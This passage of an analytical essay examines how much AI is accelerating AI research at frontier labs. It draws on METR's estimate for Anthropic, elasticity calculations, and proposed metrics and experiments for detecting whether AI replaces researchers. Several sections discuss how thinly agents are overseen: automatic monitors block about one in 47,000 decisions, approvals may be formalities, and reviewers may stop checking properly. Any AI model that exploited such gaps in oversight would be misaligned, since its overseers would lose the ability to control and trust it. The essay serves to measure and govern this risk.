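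The reply works better as an objection than as a forecast. Economic estimates don't extend to a thousandfold increase, so σ over that range could be higher or lower than they suggest, and a σ of 1 there is also an extrapolation. Values of σ far below 0.5 look unlikely for the increases labs have seen so far, but there is no evidence about the third column of the table.

### Does an elasticity measured on people apply to AI?

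Whitfill and Wu's data cover only human labor. They assume that AI contributed no cognitive labor before 2025, an assumption they consider borderline for 2024, and they treat all employees as equally productive. When they add AI copies to the headcount, they keep σ the same.

One problem with this is that relative prices would move in the opposite direction in a lab where AI does the research. Between 2014 and 2024, labor became more expensive relative to compute, so labs economized on people. When AI does the research, the cost of labor is the cost of running a copy of the AI, which falls relative to the price of compute whenever better software lets a copy run on fewer chips. The lab would then want to economize on experiments instead. The CES formula assumes the same elasticity of substitution in both situations, but the data include no labs in the second.

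Another difference is that a lab can convert AI researchers into compute for experiments by reassigning their chips, which it can't do with human researchers. Suppose half of a lab's chips run AI researchers and half run experiments. If software improves until a tenth of the first half is enough for all the thinking the lab can use, the lab can move the rest to experiments, which gives it 1.9 times as much compute for them. With σ at 0.5, this raises the maximum research speed from 2.2 to 4.2. Compute still limits research speed, but less than it would with human researchers.

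The biggest uncertainty is whether AI would need less compute than human researchers to learn the same thing. Whitfill and Wu note in a footnote that x, the benefit from extrapolating small runs, doesn't affect their conclusions if it stays constant, for instance because AI extrapolates no better than people do. But if AI could learn as much from runs a tenth as large as the ones people need, a lab would get ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips. Research could then speed up tenfold even if labor and experiments were perfect complements. An estimate of σ from human researchers would not capture this speedup, because the change would be in x.

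Recent AI systems don't seem especially good at making the most of limited compute. The agents in Epoch's InnovationEval used some of their compute to rerun nearly identical experiments, and a careful human researcher would have learned more from the same compute. This may change quickly if AI's research taste keeps improving.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Researchers can also estimate directly how fast a lab's models are improving, rather than multiplying separate estimates of σ and uplift. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people did the work and held some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development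 amid slowdown calls*, add that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

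The interval covers only part of the uncertainty, since different analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgment is a factor of about 2 for well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

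Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica. It tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

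That last finding bears on the dispute about compute, but outsiders can't examine it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for the 80%, so readers can't tell how METR separated AI's contribution from that of new hires or a lucky new training method. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. This is believable, since a detailed account of what limits research at a leading lab would be useful to its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it couldn't discuss.

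Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's statements, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

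In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR was more critical in May, when it found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it might imminently meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks it already has.

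The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03. A company that uses 2 as a threshold should decide in advance what it will do when it can't tell which side it is on.

### Working backwards from the pace to uplift

Greenblatt's conversion also works in reverse. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone would raise the pace to 1.72. For that, research must go 2.08 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 3.8 if the exponent is 0.55. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other estimates, with the simplifying assumption that AI's share is always 80%.

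| METR's estimate of the acceleration | Uplift if the labor exponent is 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 5.5 | 8.7 | 52 |

METR's assessment is probably the best evidence about acceleration at a lab, but it is compatible with an uplift of 1.2 or 52. Even its main estimate spans a roughly fourfold range.

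Cotra's estimate of the labor speed-up is higher than the middle of the table. She assumes AI is roughly doubling overall progress, which she estimates requires software to improve two to three times as fast. She gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so labor has to speed up by the square of the research speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because a lab that improves its software faster also runs out of easy improvements faster.

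The size of this last adjustment depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a lab has to double its research input every year to maintain its pace of progress, and does so by hiring people and buying chips. With AI's help, it then improves its software 2.5 times as fast for six months, making 15 months' worth of progress. To continue at that speed, it needs 2.4 times the research input it had at the start of those six months. Normal growth supplies a factor of 1.4, so AI's original 2.5-fold contribution has to grow by a factor of 1.7. With Greenblatt's exponents, the uplift needed to sustain a doubled pace rises from 5.3 to almost 14 in half a year.

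Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds encouraging for her estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence, given how badly people have judged their own speed-ups. She is right that the present uplift could be higher than the average for the year, since the models Anthropic used in its research kept improving. Greenblatt made a related point in April. Anthropic had argued in its system card that any speed-up from AI in developing Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and so gave no reason to worry about Mythos Preview itself. He thinks this is backward, because if weaker models provided a large acceleration, a stronger one should provide more.

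The result is hard to reconcile with estimates from individual researchers. Kwa's central estimate of uplift for the second quarter of 2026, based on how much code Anthropic's staff produced, was 2.5. With Greenblatt's weights, that uplift can make research at most 1.83 times as fast, even if labor and compute are perfect substitutes, but the main estimate requires research to be 2.08 times as fast. So either uplift was higher than 2.5 for most of the year, or labor matters more than Greenblatt thinks, or AI was speeding up progress in ways that Kwa's method doesn't count. Kwa left out help with work other than coding, and research that agents did without anyone's attention might not count as an increase in people's productivity.

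A whole-lab figure could in principle also put a lower bound on σ. If faster labor alone made research 2.08 times as fast, the highest possible research speed must be at least that, which rules out any σ below about 0.48 with Greenblatt's weights. The bound is 0.38 if the exponent on labor is 0.7, and 0.67 if it is 0.3. Above the bound, the research speed alone can't determine both σ and uplift, because a speed of 2.08 could come from an uplift of 3.8 with σ at 1, 6.2 with σ at 0.6, or 18 with σ at 0.5.

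Even the lower limit holds only if AI's sole effect was to add labor. If AI also helped Anthropic learn more from small experiments, research could have doubled in speed even if labor and experiments were perfect complements. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks may well cover this.

The pace of progress also isn't enough to determine how much of the work people were doing. A lab could have 3.8 times its original research labor because agents make every researcher faster, or because unattended agents add 2.8 times as much labor as the researchers supply. If the researchers stopped working, research would stop in a lab whose agents need users, but a lab with unattended agents would still do research about 1.8 times as fast as it did before it had AI.

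## What data would show AI replacing researchers?

A lab's spending records might be used to estimate the elasticity of substitution between people and AI, which the studies of assisted workers don't measure. Labs constantly decide how many people to hire and how much AI to run, and those decisions depend on how well one can replace the other. A more direct test would measure how much research a lab's agents can do without its researchers, but no lab is likely to halt its researchers' work just to run that test.

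### Estimating the elasticity from what labs buy

Let A be the amount of AI work a lab uses, H the hours its researchers work, p the price of a unit of AI work and w the hourly wage. A lab that minimizes its costs will choose

A/H = c·(w/p)^σ

where c is a constant and σ is now the elasticity between human and AI labor. Whitfill and Wu used the same kind of equation for labor and compute.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose AI research work gets cheaper at the same rate, wages stay the same, and a lab starts by spending $10 on AI work for every $100 of wages.

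| σ between people and AI | AI work per human hour after a year | AI spending relative to wages | AI spending per $100 of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times as much | Falls to 28% of its old level | $2.80 |
| 1 | 13 times as much | Stays level | $10 |
| 2 | 169 times as much | Rises 13-fold | $130 |

The same calculation can be used to estimate σ from changes in spending and price. If AI spending per dollar of wages tripled while the price fell 13-fold, σ would be 1 + ln 3/ln 13, or about 1.4. Even if the size of the price drop were unknown, a rise in relative spending would show that σ was above 1.

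In the CES formula, a lab without people produces nothing if σ is 1 or less, but something if σ is higher. With σ at 2 and equal weights on people and AI, a lab that lost all its people would keep a quarter of its output. The estimate of σ would come from labs that still have people, so applying it to a lab without them is risky, but it would at least be an estimate of the right elasticity.

Unfortunately, labs buy better AI each year, not the same AI at a lower price. The new AI can do tasks that the old AI couldn't, so labs would want more of it even if the price hadn't changed. In the example where relative spending tripled, the true σ could be 0.5 if the new abilities alone had raised spending about 11-fold. Diamond and colleagues found the same problem with capital and labor. A cleaner estimate would need a change in price without a change in quality, such as a price cut on an existing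 model.

Slow adoption can make good substitutes look like complements. Suppose σ is 2, but after a year the lab has moved only a third of the way, on a logarithmic scale, to its eventual mix of AI and human work. AI work per human hour has then risen 5.5-fold instead of 169-fold, so the formula gives a σ of 0.67.

A shortage of compute could make the estimated σ equal 1 whatever its true value. If a lab reserves a fixed number of chips for its agents, and better software lets each chip do 13 times as much work, the lab gets 13 times as much AI work for the same money. Invoices also omit the real price of that work, which is what the chips would have been worth in experiments or in serving customers.

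Leading labs are also growing quickly, so they hire while they automate. A lab with 100 researchers that wants to do three times as much research would need 300 without AI. With AI, it might grow to 150 and have AI do half of the work. The formula allows for this because it uses the ratio of AI work to human hours. But if the lab increasingly hires people before it needs them, or keeps people it could replace so that they don't join a competitor, the estimate of σ will be too low.

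### Which company records would move differently?

Other company records might show replacement without an elasticity estimate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much of AI research AI does and how well people oversee it. The paper defines automation broadly, from using AI to suggest hypotheses to having teams of artificial researchers do the whole job, so many of the metrics would rise even if AI only assisted people. The table shows how five of them would probably move if AI assisted researchers and if it replaced them.

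| Metric | If AI assists researchers | If AI replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | People spend more time directing and checking AI as it does more | AI does more work without taking more of people's time |
| Headcount | Can rise or fall | Falls relative to the amount of research, first in the jobs AI can do |
| Compute's share of research spending | Can rise or fall | Approaches 100% |
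| Compute used by agents inside the lab | Grows with the number of users and how much each can supervise | Can grow without either |
| List of what AI may do without approval | People approve the important steps | AI can start training runs or change production code by itself |

Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' time with software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. It would separate ordinary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, from work with AI, such as writing prompts and reviewing outputs. They would treat a large shift towards work with AI as strong evidence of automation. Such a shift would be weaker evidence of replacement, because a researcher who spends all day directing agents is still indispensable if the agents stop when the researcher does.

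Human time per hour of agent work would be more useful. If reviewing still takes up half of everybody's week after the agents' hours grow tenfold, each agent-hour gets a tenth of the attention it used to. The agents may need less checking, or people may have stopped checking properly. Another proposed metric could help show which is true by tracking how many AI-written outputs turn out to have defects at each level of human review. If lightly reviewed work has no more defects than thoroughly reviewed work of the same kind, the reviewers probably aren't adding much.

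Headcount would be a late sign. Chan and colleagues cite Gans and Goldfarb's argument that people become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so a lab might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without researchers. The mix of jobs may change sooner. In *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Beers and colleagues suggest watching for companies that lay off entry-level research engineers while hiring research scientists, which would suggest that the companies expect AI to take over the engineers' work soon. A widening gap between the best and worst performers would instead suggest that AI is assisting people, since some may be much better than others at using it.

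Compute's share of research spending is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because it can rise even when AI does no more of the research. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on researchers, $300 million on training and experiments, and $20 million on running agents. Compute is then 76% of the total. If the lab uses five times as much agent labor at the same price, the share rises to 80%. If it instead doubles its spending on training and experiments, the share rises to 86%. The ratio of spending on agents to researchers' wages would be a better measure of how much AI is replacing researchers.

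Chan and colleagues expect compute's share to rise as AI takes over more work, but it doesn't have to. After the 13-fold price cut in the example, with σ at 0.5, the lab uses 3.6 times as much AI work per human hour but spends less on it.

For compute, they recommend comparing what a lab's own agents use with what its customers use, so that the company's general growth doesn't look like automation. This still wouldn't distinguish agents that a user is watching from agents that have run unattended for a day. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute used for those designed mainly by AI. A lab that gives most of its scarce chips to experiments designed mainly by AI evidently trusts AI's research judgment, which high spending on coding agents wouldn't show.

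Permission lists are the most direct of the five, because an AI that needs a person's approval for each training run can't run a lab alone. But the approval may be a formality that takes 30 seconds, or staff may grant exceptions so freely that the written rule has little effect. Chan and colleagues warn about both. They also propose asking staff about individual high-stakes decisions, including whether people adopted an AI's recommendation without significant changes. Companies could collect the answers during their normal approval process, although researchers may not like to admit how much they relied on AI.

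Most of these records describe automation that has already happened. They could also barely change at the most important moment. If people do only one essential thing, such as setting the direction of research, an AI that learns to do it might have little effect on the time logs or the capital share.

### What the companies have published

In September 2026, Anthropic published something close to a measure of substitution. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things for labs to report: how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate their compute.

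The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's involvement on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely without people). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

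By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

On a strict reading, the automated share, f, in these figures is zero. If supervision takes almost no time, f could be close to 26%. With tasks in fixed proportions, that gives an uplift of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. For a lab to reach a total uplift of 2, AI would also have to make people about 1.5 times as fast at everything else, so even then assistance would account for a good part of the gain.

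The share of tasks Claude leads can also differ from its share of the time. If the 26 tasks in every 100 that Claude leads used to take an hour each, and the other 74 took ten hours each, Claude leads only about 3% of the work by pre-AI time. Claude also graded Claude, which is a slight concern, though a constant bias could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

Forecasters are already extrapolating the index. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that full automation is plausibly near by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. For example, a logistic curve through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% by about February 2027. All these projections concern work that Claude leads under supervision, so they also require an assumption about when supervision will stop being necessary.

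IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. People clearly aren't approving most of what the agents do. But these figures cover only safety monitoring, not the time researchers spend reading and correcting their own agents' work.

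Anthropic's earlier accounts of delegation are less precise. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and studied its own Claude Code data in August 2025. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a visual summary of the results, shows that the number of consecutive actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. According to the summary, nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the Claude-assisted work. That work may be valuable, but it doesn't replace a researcher's labor, so it shouldn't count towards f.

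Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes what people delegate as they come to trust a colleague. A beginner gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken button. A more experienced colleague gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An AI that replaced all of a lab's researchers would have to do all three.

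The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test of research judgment, in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is better evidence about replacement than Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer, because it compares AI's decisions directly with a person's. But it doesn't show whether Claude would have brought the research to those points by itself.

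In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, write code faster and run more experiments. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. So the intern may replace days of a researcher's work at a time, but the lab still depends on its researchers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it says that system will also work under human supervision.

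A second post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of November 18, covers how much the company uses agents relative to its human labor costs, and how its researchers divide their time. The comparison with labor costs is close to the spending ratio in the elasticity calculation. If OpenAI kept publishing that comparison, along with the price of a fixed kind of agent work, outsiders could try to estimate σ for at least one lab.

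Chan and colleagues cite a statement from Alphabet's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that AI generates 50% of new code at Google, its subsidiary. Like Anthropic's 80%, this figure could be true whether engineers check all of that code or none of it.

### Why the evidence is patchy

Toner and colleagues based their CSET report on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They found that almost all evidence about the automation of AI research came from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They explained that companies often have little incentive to collect the data, that releasing it may help competitors, and that companies may prefer to publish whatever supports the story they are telling investors.

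The companies have published much more since then, but the releases are still voluntary. Each company chooses its own definitions, so Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's research intern can't be compared directly. Outside access helps only partly, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it considered most informative. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, who will monitor these metrics with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

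Toner and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI do little to make companies disclose such indicators. They suggest companies could give detailed figures to governments and a more general account to the public. But they are wary of strict legal requirements, because companies now share some information with officials informally and might share less if their lawyers had to approve it.

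More data may not settle whether AI will replace researchers. At the workshop, people who expected a plateau and people who expected rapid automation could both explain away evidence against their view. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, the first group can see a basic limit on its intelligence, while the second can blame poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over a growing share of tasks, the first group can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. Some participants also thought that research might keep creating new kinds of work for people, so AI could take over every task researchers do today without replacing them.

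The CSET report doesn't cleanly separate work in which AI helps researchers from work in which it completely replaces them. Toner and colleagues say they chose this for simplicity, because real projects mix the two. That is reasonable for a survey of the field, but a company could publish every indicator they list without showing whether it still needs its researchers.

### Experiments that vary human time

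A lab could learn more by varying how much human time its projects get. Suppose it randomly gives each of 60 similar research projects 40 hours of a researcher's time, 20 hours, 10 hours, 24 minutes or none. Every project gets the same AI and compute, and graders score the results without knowing which group they came from. The table shows the output that the CES formula predicts if people and AI have equal weights, as a share of the output with 40 hours.

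| σ between people and AI | 20 hours | 10 hours | 24 minutes | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 73% | 56% | 30% | 25% |

Halving people's time would barely distinguish the three predictions, since they are within six percentage points of each other. Groups with almost no human time are the informative ones. They also reduce reliance on the CES formula, because there is no need to extrapolate from a well-staffed project to an unattended one.

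Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that put developers off METR's successor trial. But the lab would still need to list the projects before the random draw, or researchers might withhold those they didn't trust to an agent. It would also have to limit total compute, including the compute used to run the agents. Otherwise an unattended agent might make up for the missing researcher by running many extra experiments, and the result would partly measure how well compute replaces people.

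Writing the project description takes human work too, so the lab could also randomize how much the AI is told. The first group of projects would start with a detailed specification, the second with only a goal, and the third with no problem chosen, so the AI would have to choose one. An AI that does well with no human time in the first group but fails in the other two can replace the people who carry out research, but not those who plan it.

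Adding an AI-only group to a trial of assisted people would be cheaper, because most of the cost lies in recruiting skilled people. Once a trial such as METR's pilot has recruited them, running the AI unattended on the same task costs little more than the compute. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing AI-only and assisted groups, with rules fixed in advance for how people and AI may interact.

The rules for how people and AI work together affect what the comparison means. If people only supervise and the combination still beats AI alone, supervision improves the work. If people and AI do separate parts without seeing each other's work, the same result could just mean more labor. The AI-only group also needs a rule for choosing which attempt to submit, because a person who picks the best of ten attempts is doing a researcher's job.

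Results would go out of date when the next model came out, and Chan and colleagues point out that human performance is hard to reproduce. The AI-only runs don't have this problem. If a lab kept its projects secret so that they didn't end up in training data, it could repeat those runs with every new model and see how close each model came to what people had achieved with the old one.
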